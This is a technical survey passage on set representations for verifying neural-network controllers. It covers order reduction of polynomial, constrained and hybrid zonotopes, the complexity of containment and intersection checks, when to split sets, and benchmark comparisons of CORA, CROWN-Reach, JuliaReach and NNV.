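| Van der Pol oscillator, 2 variables, no splitting | 9.33 s, no proof | 13.38 s, no proof | 16.52 s, proof |
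| Drivetrain, 11 variables | 221 s, with splitting | 93 s, with splitting | 15 s, without splitting |

For the oscillator, the proof had to show that the motion settles into a stable cycle. One cycle took more than 1,300 time steps, and the program reduced the set to at most 100 generators after each step. The reduced sets kept enough of the curvature for the proof to succeed. For the drivetrain, the specification was a lower limit on the engine's torque after 1.5 seconds, and verifying it with the other two kinds of set required splitting.

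The other two tests used an order of only 10. A spacecraft docking model with four variables therefore had at most 40 generators, and the program still proved every specification. The program took 10.1 seconds, compared with 11.8 for CORA with ordinary zonotopes and 18.7 for the Taylor model tool Flow*, though the tools ran on different computers. A gene network model took 6 seconds with 12 variables and 122 seconds with 48.

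These results show that a curved set can keep its advantage after order reduction. How much restructuring contributes is unclear from these tests, because none of the four compares runs with and without it.

### Merging terms with similar exponents

Enclosing discarded terms in a zonotope is especially wasteful when they nearly cancel. Ladner and Althoff address this in their 2024 work on exponent relaxation. Their example is the set

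(2,2) + α₁α₂⁴(1,2) + α₁α₂²(-1,3).

Its first coordinate is 2 + α₁(α₂⁴ - α₂²). With both factors in [-1,1], α₂⁴ and α₂² differ by at most 0.25, when α₂² = ½, so the true range is [1.75,2.25]. An enclosing zonotope uses separate factors for α₁α₂⁴ and α₁α₂², which widens the range to [0,4].

Exponent relaxation instead replaces α₂⁴ with α₂² plus an error of at most 0.25. Both terms then contain the same product, so their generators add up to (0,5). The error contributes an independent generator of 0.25 · (1,2):

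(2,2) + α₁α₂²(0,5) + β₁(0.25,0.5).

The first coordinate now has its exact range, even if the program encloses the result in a zonotope. That zonotope has an area of 5, compared with 20 before. However, the range of the second coordinate grows slightly, from [-3,7] to [-3.5,7.5]. The number of generators stays the same, but one changes from dependent to independent.

The gain depends on the generators having opposite signs in some coordinate. If the second generator were (1,3), nothing would cancel, and merging would widen the interval bounds in both coordinates.

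The approximation works better for high powers, because they resemble each other more closely. The 10th and 12th powers differ by at most 0.067. An even and an odd power, however, differ by 2 at -1, so the procedure for a whole set does not merge them:

1. It draws a graph with one node for each dependent generator.
2. It adds an arrow from one node to another if their exponents differ for only one factor and the arrow leads to the lower exponent. The two exponents must be both even or both odd, unless the lower one is 0, and the lower one must not be below a chosen threshold.
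3. It labels each arrow with the largest difference between the two powers, and keeps only the arrow with the smallest label out of each node.
4. It picks a node that no remaining arrow points to, merges it into the node its own arrow points to, and repeats this until no arrows remain.

The graph has no cycles because exponents only decrease along the arrows. The labels ignore the directions of the generators, so the procedure can miss the pairs that would cancel best. Ladner and Althoff mention choosing opposite generators as a possible improvement.

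The threshold in the experiments is 1. With this setting, a single quadratic map of a box leaves nothing to merge, since all its exponents are 0, 1 or 2. The method becomes useful only after further polynomial maps produce higher powers.

If all the exponents in a term are even, the error has a known sign, so the program can halve the error's generator and shift the centre. However, the theorem printed in the paper shifts the centre in the wrong direction when the exponent falls, as it always does in this procedure. For the one-dimensional set α₁⁴ - α₁², the theorem gives the range [0,0.25], while reversing the shift gives the true range, [-0.25,0]. Software that used the printed sign could produce sets that are too small, which would make a proof unsound.

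The first experiment used one image and a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer. Ladner and Althoff increased the perturbation of the pixels from 0.05 to 0.075, at which point ordinary zonotopes could no longer verify the classification. They replaced the network with a smaller one that has proven error bounds, and refined its polynomials three times:

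| Output set | Split for the check | Time (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | no | 0.05 | undecided |
| Polynomial zonotope | no | 0.16 | undecided |
| Polynomial zonotope | yes | 23.22 | verified |
| Polynomial zonotope, relaxed | no | 0.27 | verified |

The check failed on the unsplit polynomial zonotope because the program had to simplify it beforehand. Relaxing the exponents first kept enough of its shape for the proof to succeed and was 86 times faster than splitting the set.

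The second experiment covered random networks of six sizes, each with sigmoid and with ReLU neurons, and repeated each of these 12 combinations 50 times. Ladner and Althoff reduced each output set with and without relaxing its exponents first, and compared the volumes of the resulting enclosures. A ratio below 1 means that relaxation gave the tighter enclosure. In the "split" columns, the enclosure without relaxation also had the benefit of splitting:

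| Network (neurons per layer) | Zonotope, unsplit | Zonotope, split | Interval box, unsplit | Interval box, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 2-10-2 | 0.70 | 3.14 | 0.73 | 2.02 |
| Sigmoid, 5-10-10-5 | 0.53 | 4.00 | 0.24 | 36.4 |
| Sigmoid, 10-50-50-50-10 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.0009 | 0.003 |
| ReLU, 2-10-2 | 0.31 | 4.96 | 0.33 | 4.10 |
| ReLU, 10-20-20-10 | 0.29 | 2.43 | 0.0032 | 441 |
| ReLU, 10-50-50-50-10 | 0.19 | 2.85 | 0.0004 | 802 |

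Without splitting, relaxation gave smaller enclosures on average for all 12 combinations. With splitting, the ordinary method was tighter for 11 of the 12, by both measures. The interval ratios look extreme because they multiply the widths in up to ten dimensions. A ratio of 802 in ten dimensions corresponds to sides about twice as long. Ladner and Althoff also compared upper bounds in random directions, which are closer to what a linear specification requires. Those ratios ranged from 0.56 to 1.98 against splitting, so relaxation recovered much of the accuracy of splitting while keeping a single set.

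All these sets are outputs of networks evaluated in isolation. In a closed loop, the new independent generators would enter further quadratic maps, an effect the experiments do not measure.

### Removing an equation from a constrained zonotope

*Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025) lists closed-form formulas for the main set operations as a major advantage of constrained zonotopes, but none of these operations removes an equality constraint. Zhang and Xu suggest reducing the sets for deep networks because their triangle method adds three equality constraints for every undecided neuron.

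Nonlinear plants can add equations much faster. Rego and colleagues give two ways to pass a constrained zonotope through a nonlinear function. One uses the mean value theorem and adds only the equations of the disturbance set. The other uses a Taylor expansion and also multiplies the equations with each other, so m equations can become 2m + m(m + 1)/2. Without reduction, 10 equations could grow to 75 after one step and 3,000 after two.

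The standard way to remove an equation, which later papers credit to Scott and colleagues, is to solve it for one factor. From a₁β₁ + … + aₚβₚ = b, the program obtains

β_c = (b - Σ_{j≠c} aⱼβⱼ)/a_c,

substitutes this expression wherever β_c occurs, and deletes both the equation and the factor. The relation in the equation survives in the new generators. What disappears is the requirement that β_c lie in [-1,1].

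Scott and colleagues' triangle, described earlier, has the generators (1.5,1), (-1.5,0.5) and (0.5,-1) and the equation β₁ + β₂ + β₃ = -1. Solving for β₃ and substituting gives the parallelogram

(-0.5,1) + β₁(1,2) + β₂(-2,1.5).

Its area is 22, twice the triangle's and the same as that of the hexagon without the equation. Removing the equation has therefore undone the entire reduction in area that the equation provided.

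Solving for β₁ or β₂ also gives an area of 22, but the shapes differ. Eliminating β₃ adds points up to 3.6 from the triangle, compared with 4.4 for β₁ and 4.9 for β₂. Zhang and Xu choose the equation and factor that minimize this maximum distance.

The elimination is exact when the remaining constraints already keep the eliminated factor within [-1,1], a case that *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020) identifies. For example, the cut β₁ ≤ 0 has the equation β₁ + ½η = -½, where η is a slack factor. Solving for β₁ gives -½ - ½η, which always lies in [-1,0], so eliminating β₁ doesn't change the set. Eliminating η instead would allow β₁ to take any value in [-1,1] and undo the cut.

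*Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* also computes inner approximations, which are simpler sets that lie inside the original. They cannot prove safety, but if the reachable set is exact, an unsafe point in its inner approximation is a real violation. On 100 random sets, inner approximations by constrained zonotopes with one fewer generator and one fewer equation were on average only slightly larger than those by ordinary zonotopes, and both were better than boxes.

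Repeating the elimination until no equations remain leaves an ordinary zonotope. Rego and colleagues do this to get quick bounds for part of their calculation, but they keep the equations in the constrained zonotope itself.

Each elimination removes one factor and one equation, so the number of factors minus the number of equations stays the same. To reduce this difference, the program treats the equations as extra coordinates. A point z belongs to the constrained zonotope exactly when (z,0) belongs to the ordinary zonotope with centre (c,-b) and generators (gᵢ,aᵢ), where aᵢ is the column of equation coefficients for factor βᵢ. The program can reduce this larger zonotope by any standard method and then convert the result back to a constrained zonotope.

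Merging two generators is exact if they are parallel in the larger space that includes their constraint coefficients, but being parallel in the original coordinates isn't enough. If the program puts a box around short generators, each one splits into independent parts. One part moves the point and the others appear only in the equations, so the original equations hold only approximately.

### Reducing hybrid zonotopes

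A hybrid zonotope also has binary factors, and these make the final check expensive. Zhang and Xu reduce such a set in three stages:

1. They let a chosen number of binary factors take any value in [-1,1]. This fills the gaps between some of the pieces. The total number of factors stays the same.
2. They treat the equations as extra coordinates and merge parallel continuous generators, which is exact. The binary factors only shift copies of the same zonotope, so one merge works for all the pieces.
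3. They solve equations for continuous factors, as for constrained zonotopes.

In the first stage, the printed algorithm takes the binary factors in the order the set stores them, without estimating which ones matter least. An earlier method can remove only binary factors whose removal leaves the set unchanged.

Zhang and Xu tested the reduction on their four-variable vehicle model for a single time step. Reducing the set raised the running time from 0.062 to 0.079 seconds and introduced an error of 0.08. Constrained zonotopes with triangles took 0.047 seconds and had an error of 0.20. Reduction could help over many steps, or when a solver has to check the set, but a one-step test cannot show whether it does.

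### The same neuron after each simplification

In the one-neuron loop, the three kinds of set lose different information. The constrained zonotope below uses Zhang and Xu's triangle, in which each of the three edges has an equation with a slack factor. Solving an equation for its slack factor deletes that edge, which has the same effect as deleting an inequality from a star set.

| Set | Simplification | Control inputs allowed at x = 0 | Range of x - u |
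|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial zonotope, closed form | none | [0,0.25] | [-1,0.25] |
| Polynomial zonotope, closed form | curved term and error boxed | [0,0.5] | [-1,0.5] |
| Constrained zonotope | none | [0,0.5] | [-1,0] |
| Constrained zonotope | edge u ≥ 0 deleted | [0,0.5] | [-1,0] |
| Constrained zonotope | edge u ≥ x deleted | [0,0.5] | [-1,1] |
| Constrained zonotope | edge u ≤ (x + 1)/2 deleted | [0,1] | [-2,0] |
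| Hybrid zonotope | none | 0 only | [-1,0] |
| Hybrid zonotope | binary factor made continuous | [0,0.5] | [-1,0] |

Reduction removes the bend from the hybrid zonotope but preserves the exact range of x - u, because the relaxation here is the full triangle. The polynomial zonotope loses its curvature and encloses the set less tightly. The loss for the constrained zonotope depends on which edge is removed. Tran and colleagues' results on the aircraft networks suggest that keeping or removing a single lower edge can determine whether many proofs succeed.

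Choosing which edge to delete by distance can pick the wrong one. Deleting u ≥ x adds points up to 0.71 from the original set, compared with 0.89 for the upper edge and 1 for u ≥ 0. Yet it widens the range of x - u to [-1,1], while deleting u ≥ 0 leaves the range exact. The program can avoid the choice at first in this example by solving the equation for u ≥ 0 for the factor of u instead of the slack factor. This doesn't enlarge the set, because the other two edges already keep u at or below 1. Once no such exact eliminations remain, the distance rule has the same weakness as ranking generators by length. Both measure the change in the current set, while the proof depends on how that change affects later states and the check against the specification.

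## What it costs to check a specification, with one set or with many

After computing a reachable set, a verifier must compare it with the specification. The comparison is hardest for the kinds of set that can fit a bent reachable set most closely.

Checking most specifications means finding how far the reachable set extends in a given direction, whether it overlaps an unsafe set, or whether it lies inside a goal set. Knowing how far it extends is often enough to answer the other two questions. If the unsafe states are those with a·x ≥ s, the reachable set avoids them exactly when the maximum of a·x over the set is below s. If linear inequalities define the goal set, computing one such maximum per inequality shows whether the reachable set lies inside it.

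### Formulas, linear programs and mixed-integer programs

On a zonotope, the largest value of a·x is

a·c + |a·g₁| + |a·g₂| + … + |a·gₚ|,

because each factor can take whichever sign increases the sum. The constraints of a constrained zonotope or star set tie the factors together, so the program has to solve a linear program, which takes polynomial time. A hybrid zonotope requires a mixed-integer program, which can take exponential time. For a polynomial zonotope, the usual method is to enclose the set in a zonotope and split it if the enclosure is too loose.

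| Set | Largest value in a direction | Overlap with an unsafe polytope | Containment in a goal set defined by inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | formula | one linear program | one formula per inequality |
| Constrained zonotope or star set | one linear program | one linear program | one linear program per inequality |
| Hybrid zonotope | one mixed-integer program | one mixed-integer program | one mixed-integer program per inequality |
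| Polynomial zonotope | enclosure, then splitting | enclosure, then splitting | enclosure, then splitting, per inequality |

Even for a zonotope, checking for overlap with a polytope takes more than a formula, because a single point in the zonotope must satisfy all the polytope's inequalities at once. To check whether two zonotopes overlap, *ZAPP! Zonotope Agreement of Prediction and Planning for Continuous-Time Collision Avoidance* (2024) adds the generators of the first to the second and tests whether the enlarged zonotope contains the centre of the first. In general, that test also needs a linear program or an iterative method.

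One linear program is quick to solve, but a star set may need two to bound each neuron's input. For the car-following controller, with 100 neurons and 50 control cycles, that is up to 10,000 linear programs before the verifier checks any distance. *NNV* reduces the number by first estimating the ranges from the coefficient bounds alone.

*Hybrid zonotopes* (Bird, Pangborn and colleagues, 2021) introduced the representation for systems that switch between modes. To keep the set small, the paper uses a binary tree to record which combinations of binary factors give non-empty pieces.

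A program can also limit the number of binary factors. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* ranks the undecided neurons of all time steps by the area of their triangle relaxation, which is ½|l|u for an input range [l,u]. The highest-ranked neurons keep their exact graphs, up to a chosen limit, and triangles replace the rest. This rule has the same weakness as ranking generators by length, because a large triangle may have little effect on the specification check.

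### When the goal set is itself a zonotope

The containment column of the table assumes that inequalities define the goal set, which is usually true because a goal is often a box. But verification may also involve comparing two computed sets. If the reachable set after some cycle lies inside the set from an earlier cycle, later states stay within the sets already computed, and the proof holds for all time.

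When both sets are given by generators, checking whether one contains the other is much harder. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, describe this problem as co-NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in every case unless P = NP. Converting the outer zonotope to inequalities does not help, because it needs one inequality per face, and a zonotope with 600 generators in 12 dimensions can have more than 10²³ faces.

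Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, give a sufficient test that needs only one linear program. Let the inner zonotope have centre c and generator matrix G, and the outer one centre d and generator matrix H. The program looks for a matrix X and a vector γ with

G = HX, c - d = Hγ, and |γᵢ| + Σⱼ|Xᵢⱼ| ≤ 1 for every row i.

If such X and γ exist, then for any factors β of the inner set, Xβ + γ are valid factors of the outer set that give the same point. The test can fail even when the outer set contains the inner one, because the same X and γ must work for every point.

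Kulmburg and colleagues prove that the test can overstate how much the outer set must grow to contain the inner one by a factor of at most √m, where m is the number of generators of the inner set, plus one if the centres differ. With 100 generators and a common centre, the bound is 10. The test is exact if the outer set is a box or a parallelotope, and Kulmburg and colleagues call it surprisingly accurate in practice. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) uses a version for constrained zonotopes, with extra equations that relate the two sets of constraints.

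*Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) improves the worst-case factor to the order of √(d/log d), where d is the dimension, regardless of the number of generators. The algorithm samples points of the inner set at random and tests whether the outer set contains them. A sampled point outside the outer set disproves containment, but a positive answer has a small chance of being wrong. A safety proof can't rely on such an answer, so the linear program remains more useful for verification.

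### The quick bound for a polynomial zonotope

For a polynomial zonotope, Kochdumper and colleagues bound each coordinate with a formula that resembles the one for zonotopes. Let H contain the dependent generators whose exponents are all even, and K the other dependent generators. Every coordinate of the set then lies in

c + ½Σ_H gᵢ ± (½Σ_H |gᵢ| + Σ_K |gᵢ| + Σ |rⱼ|),

where the last sum covers the independent generators. Half of each generator in H moves to the centre, because its product of factors cannot be negative. To bound a·x, the program first multiplies the centre and all the generators by a.

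In the one-neuron loop, the closed-form quadratic gives the next state

-0.125 + 0.5α₁ - 0.25α₁² - 0.125β₁.

Only α₁² has an even exponent, so the midpoint is -0.125 - 0.125 = -0.25 and the half-width is 0.125 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.75. The formula gives [-1,0.5], the same as the linear relaxation, although the set only covers [-1,0.25]. If states from 0.3 upwards were unsafe, the check would fail even though the set avoids them. Exponent relaxation can tighten such bounds by merging terms that nearly cancel, but it can't merge any terms here because one exponent is odd and the other is even.

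The same formula supplies the input range of every neuron, so loose bounds enlarge the set itself as well as the answer to the final query. Suppose the next state x feeds a ReLU neuron that computes max(0, x). The closed form has an error interval 0.22 wide on the quick range [-1,0.5], compared with 0.16 on the true range [-1,0.25]. For a neuron that computes max(0, x - 0.3), the true input range is [-1.3,-0.05], so the output is always 0 and needs no approximation. The quick range is [-1.3,0.2], so the program treats the neuron as undecided and adds an error interval 0.15 wide. That error widens the input ranges in the next layer.

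### Why intersection checking is hard

Computing the exact range would remedy this, but Huang, Luo and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* that it is NP-hard, even if the unsafe set is a half-space and each term is a product of only two factors.

The proof turns a graph problem into a polynomial zonotope. Each vertex i becomes a factor αᵢ, and each edge between i and j becomes the term ½αᵢαⱼ. The sum of these terms reaches its minimum at a point where every factor is -1 or 1, which divides the vertices into two groups. An edge between the groups contributes -½ and an edge within a group contributes ½. Minimising the sum therefore gives the smallest number of edges to delete so that no edge remains within a group, and finding that number is known to be NP-hard.

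A triangle shows the difference between the exact range and the quick bound. Its polynomial is

½α₁α₂ + ½α₂α₃ + ½α₁α₃.

At least two of the three points must share a group, so the minimum is -½. The quick bound treats the edges as independent and gives -1.5.

In practice, programs enclose the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary zonotope and check whether the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set. If it does, they check whether a point sampled from the polynomial zonotope is unsafe. If the point is safe, they split one factor's range at zero and repeat on both halves. An unsafe point proves only that the computed set overlaps the unsafe set, because the system may never reach that point.

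In the one-neuron loop, splitting α₁ once lowers the upper bound from 0.5 to 0.3125. Splitting the upper half again lowers it to about 0.266, which proves that the set avoids states of 0.3 or more. The true value is 0.25, and each split cuts the bound's excess over it to a quarter.

Huang and colleagues found two reasons why splitting may not work well in general. One is that it can loosen the enclosure. For example, the quick bound for α₁² is [0,1], which is exact. Splitting at zero replaces α₁ with ±½(1 + α₁), whose square is ¼ + ½α₁ + ¼α₁². The new linear term can be negative, so the bound becomes [-¼,1]. A program can avoid this particular loss by also keeping the bound from before the split.

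The quick bound can also be arbitrarily loose. For α in [-1,1], the polynomials 4α³ - 3α and 16α⁵ - 20α³ + 5α both stay within [-1,1], but their quick bounds are [-7,7] and [-41,41]. These are Chebyshev polynomials, which stay within [-1,1] at every degree, while their quick bounds keep growing.

Huang and colleagues do not propose a new algorithm. They prove that the existing one converges if it keeps returning to every factor, for example by splitting the factors in turn. After each full round, the total length of the dependent generators is at most ρ times what it was, where

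ρ = 1 - 2^(-k)

and k is the largest total degree of any term. For terms with two factors, ρ is ¾. The difficulty is the length of a round. With 50 factors, one round of splitting every piece produces 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, pieces. A rule that always splits the factor that looks most promising may never reach some of the others, and then the guarantee does not apply.

Huang and colleagues' only measurement is a plot of a reachable set with about 50 dependent factors. CORA's enclosure was still far from the true boundary after more than an hour, and they note that even 40 splits would not have split every factor. In their later work on linear systems with uncertain parameters, they report a plot that took about two hours and could still be loose. Neither system contains a neural network. A plot also has to be tight along the whole boundary, whereas a safety check only needs to be tight near the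 unsafe states.

The hour-long plot also shows a weakness of this particular algorithm, not of polynomial zonotopes. No factor in that set had an exponent above one, so the extreme values in any direction occur where all factors are -1 or 1. Huang and colleagues found true boundary points by searching those corners. For general polynomials, they mention sum-of-squares programming, which gives guaranteed bounds but may require very large semidefinite programs. Methods that find only local optima are faster but could miss an unsafe point.

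### What hardness does and does not imply

An NP-hardness result concerns the worst case, so a particular controller may still be easy to verify. It does not affect soundness, because a program that stops early can return "unknown".

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that deciding whether a ReLU network ever has a positive output is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. A method that could always compute the exact output set and find its largest value in polynomial time would solve this problem, so no such method exists unless P = NP, whatever kind of set it uses. Queries on star sets are fast because the program has either accepted a convex enclosure or already split the set into pieces. With hybrid zonotopes, the solver has to do the splitting.

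A ReLU network with few inputs cannot produce the 2ᵛ pieces usually given as the worst case for exact analysis of v neurons. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons, each neuron switches along a line, and 50 lines divide the plane into at most 1,276 regions. With 12 inputs, the limit for the same layer is about 170 billion. For networks with d inputs and ℓ - 1 hidden layers of at most n neurons each, Froese and colleagues give a limit on the order of n^((ℓ-1)d). They also prove that going through these regions one by one is essentially the best possible strategy in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in complexity theory.

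This is less reassuring in a closed loop, because each control cycle applies the network again. Several cycles with a linear plant behave like one deeper network, and the limit on the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of cycles. The actual number can be far smaller. For example, Zhang and colleagues' double integrator had only eight pieces after five steps.

### The case against splitting

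A program that splits the initial set once into 64 pieces must propagate all 64 through every cycle. Over 50 cycles, that takes 3,200 passes through the network instead of 50. If the program also splits during the run, the number of pieces can multiply at every cycle. Kochdumper and colleagues report that early methods based on exact ReLU analysis had to merge their pieces into convex hulls or boxes for this reason, which often lost much of the accuracy they had gained. Ladner and Althoff prefer a single set for closed loops because splitting requires many more evaluations of the network.

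Splitting is also harder in high dimensions, because halving a box along every axis gives four pieces in two dimensions but 4,096 in the quadrotor's 12. In each piece, the error of a linearised plant falls to about a quarter, and that of a quadratic expansion to about an eighth. In 12 dimensions, splitting is practical only if a few directions cause most of the error.

*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) gives an upper limit of 2ᴺ sets for a single ReLU layer applied to N pixels. For a 28 by 28 image, this worst case is about 10²³⁶ sets, more than any computer could check.

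### The case for splitting

Splitting the initial set before running the network reduces errors that no later query can remove. In the one-neuron loop, the computed set contains 0.25, so splitting that set afterwards cannot prove that the system avoids 0.2. Splitting the initial interval at zero instead makes the computed set of next states exact. In a larger network, smaller initial sets leave fewer neurons undecided and reduce the approximation errors in those that remain.

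The pieces are also independent, so a program can analyse them in parallel and discard each one as soon as it is proven safe. Only pieces that still overlap the unsafe states need further splitting. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, verifiers that split usually combine splitting with rough bounds that are very fast to compute. For closed loops, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) treats even the exact one-step problem as intractable in practice. Its method replaces the controller with linear bounds that hold over the current set, then optimises over that set to find the extreme next states.

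Splitting a set into many pieces that are each quick to compute does not always work better than computing a single, more precise set. In Zhang and Xu's five-step test on a double integrator, a single constrained zonotope, which keeps the relation between the state and the control input, was faster and far more accurate than linear programming with splitting. The double integrator has only two state variables, which should favour splitting.

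Tight enclosures can also be combined with splitting. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, Kochdumper and colleagues passed polynomial zonotopes through the network and recursively split the initial set whenever the result was inconclusive. Tighter enclosures reduce the number of pieces needed, and each split reduces the errors that made the result inconclusive.

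## What benchmarks show about tightness and running time

Supporters of polynomial zonotopes argue that a tight curved set is worth the extra computation because the verifier can track one set where other methods need hundreds of pieces. The measurements come mainly from the paper that first applied the method to neural controllers and from the yearly closed-loop competition, which CORA joined in 2022. Both mostly report verdicts and running times rather than set sizes, so the best available sign of a tight enclosure is a proof that succeeds without splitting.

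### The comparison published with the method

Kochdumper and colleagues first compared enclosures visually. They generated random ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks, each with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and used the square [-1,1] × [-1,1] as the input set. They plotted each exact image with its enclosures by zonotopes, star sets (ReLU only), Taylor models (sigmoid and tanh only) and polynomial zonotopes. The zonotopes and star sets are convex, so they filled in the hollows of the exact image. The Taylor models followed its shape to some extent, and the polynomial zonotopes fitted it best. The paper doesn't report the enclosures' areas, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

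A network with one hidden layer is close to the best case for this method, because the quick bounds on the neurons' inputs are exact when the input set is a box, and no later layer squares the approximation errors. It is also a weak test of the claim that remainders grow in Taylor models, since there are no further layers in which they could grow. The visible difference from Taylor models probably comes from fitting the activation function by regression and from the box that plain Taylor model arithmetic puts around the summed errors.

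To test their polynomial zonotope verifier on networks alone, Kochdumper and colleagues chose five combinations of network and property from the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, a selection they called small but representative. They ran the verifier, with recursive splitting, on the machine used for the yearly open-loop competition, and took the times of 13 other tools from that competition's results. Their verifier took 0.16 to 0.43 seconds per proof. It was the fastest on one problem and came second, third or fourth on the others. The fastest tool on those four was nnenum, a ReLU verifier by one of the paper's authors, which took 0.05 to 0.08 seconds. The star-based tool NNV proved one of the five. These results are consistent with the paper's claim, which is only that the method is about as fast as the best tool on some problems.

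They make a much stronger claim for closed loops, where they write that their method outperforms all other state-of-the-art approaches. Their comparison covers 18 combinations of a plant and a controller, and polynomial zonotopes verified 17. These six show the range of results, in seconds:

| Plant and controller | Polynomial zonotopes | Fastest other tool | Slowest other tool with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
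| TORA, ReLU | 13 | 30 (Sherlock) | 2,040 (JuliaReach) |
| Unicycle, ReLU | 3 | 93 (JuliaReach) | 526 (Sherlock) |
| Car following, ReLU | 2 | 1 (JuliaReach) | 4 (Sherlock) |
| Car following, tanh | 2 | 312 (POLAR) | 1,512 (Verisig 2.0) |
| B5, sigmoid | 2 | 25 (POLAR) | 1,063 (Verisig 2.0) |
| B2, tanh | no proof | 3 (POLAR) | none |

B2 and B5 are small test systems with two and three state variables, respectively. Sherlock replaces the whole network with one polynomial fitted to samples, and Kochdumper and colleagues consider this approach often imprecise. Polynomial zonotopes were the fastest on 15 of the 18 combinations of system and controller. The exceptions were car following with a ReLU controller, a single pendulum on which they tied at one second, and B2 with a tanh controller, which only POLAR verified.

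However, Kochdumper and colleagues measured only their own tool's running times and copied the other tools' times from three earlier papers. They did this so that each tool would run with its own developers' settings and not be badly tuned by a rival, but it also means that the tools ran on different computers.

On TORA, CORA took 13 seconds and JuliaReach took 2,040. A faster computer could hardly explain that gap, and splitting the initial set explains more of it. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) lists the same time for JuliaReach, which cut the initial set into 240 boxes and analysed them one after another, at about 8.5 seconds per box. CORA needed only one set, though its proof took longer than JuliaReach's analysis of a single box.

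In that 2022 competition, each team ran its own tool on its own computer, and CORA no longer had a clear lead over POLAR. Of the seven instances both tools verified, POLAR was faster on four, including the quadrotor, where it took 647 seconds and CORA took 3,943. CORA was faster on the other three, including TORA with the ReLU controller, where it took 11 seconds without splitting and POLAR took 502 seconds with 36 boxes.

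### All tools on one server

Since 2023, the organisers have run all the tools on shared hardware. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues reported results for 12 benchmarks and four tools, with settings chosen by each tool's developers. They stressed that the aim was to show what the tools can do, not to rank them.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach bounds the network with linear functions, follows the plant with Taylor models, and splits the initial set where necessary. JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the plant. NNV did not take part in 2026, so its times below come from the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which used the same benchmarks and hardware as in 2026.

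The table omits immrax, the fourth tool of 2026, because it solves a different problem, in which the controller reacts continuously instead of at sampling times. This can change the verdict, since the single pendulum violates its specification under continuous control, while the other tools prove that it is safe with a controller that samples every 0.05 seconds.

Times are in seconds, and the number of pieces is in brackets where the developers report splitting the initial set:

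| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 26.8 |
| TORA, ReLU | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 65.6 (240) | 25.0 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 118.3 (384) |
| TORA, tanh | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 63.5 (768) |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21) | no proof |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 (12) | 99.5 (1,400) |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | no proof | 67.3 (225) | 824.7 (72) | no proof |
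| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 (1,024) | no proof | no proof |
| Navigation, standard training | 411.6 (recursive) | 134.9 (640) | no proof | no proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22.5 (25) | 7.6 | 405.3 (number not given) |
| Spacecraft docking | no proof | not listed | no proof | no proof |
| CartPole | 227.2 (smaller initial set) | not listed | not listed | no proof |

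The table omits the aircraft collision-avoidance runs, on which the tools agree. It also omits two benchmarks whose specifications are false, because a counterexample can be found without a tight reachable set. Including these, CORA and CROWN-Reach each reached 21 verdicts in 2026. One of CORA's verdicts is the CartPole proof, which covers only a reduced initial set.

In the earlier comparison, CORA took 3 seconds on the unicycle and JuliaReach took 93. On the shared server, JuliaReach is slightly faster than CORA, although it still splits the initial set. On TORA with the ReLU controller, CORA's lead over JuliaReach has shrunk from a factor of 157 to 7. CROWN-Reach is faster than both with 12 pieces, so a few pieces that are each quick to compute can evidently take less time than one curved set.

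### The quadrotor and the double pendulum

Polynomial zonotopes show their clearest advantage on the quadrotor benchmark. Six of the quadrotor's 12 state variables can start anywhere in [-0.4,0.4], and CORA propagated this whole set in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the set into 1,024 pieces and took 104 times as long, even though it analysed them in parallel on a 64-core server. JuliaReach failed on the full initial set but succeeded on one 100 times narrower in each of the six directions. A set representation that stays tight without splitting is most useful when this many directions are uncertain.

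The other tools did better than CORA on the double pendulum, which has two links and four state variables. CORA stopped without a verdict after 5.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach proved the specification in 67 seconds by splitting the initial set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach proved it in 14 minutes with 72 pieces. Sasaki and colleagues mention no attempt to split the initial set with CORA, so its failure to find a proof may be due as much to its settings as to polynomial zonotopes.

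The curvature of the sets seems to matter little on several easier benchmarks. On TORA with the tanh and sigmoid controllers, JuliaReach used ordinary zonotopes for the network and no splitting, and it was 20 to 32 times as fast as CORA. The initial set is only 0.02 to 0.03 wide in each direction, and an activation function is nearly a straight line over such short ranges. Xie and Alanwar similarly found that Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials gave almost identical enclosures on this set.

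### The two benchmarks that remain open

No tool has proved the spacecraft docking specification, which requires the spacecraft's speed to stay below 0.2 plus 0.002054 times its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification being nonlinear, the only one in the competition that is. But CORA's reachable set explodes regardless of the specification, so the nonlinearity cannot be CORA's main problem.

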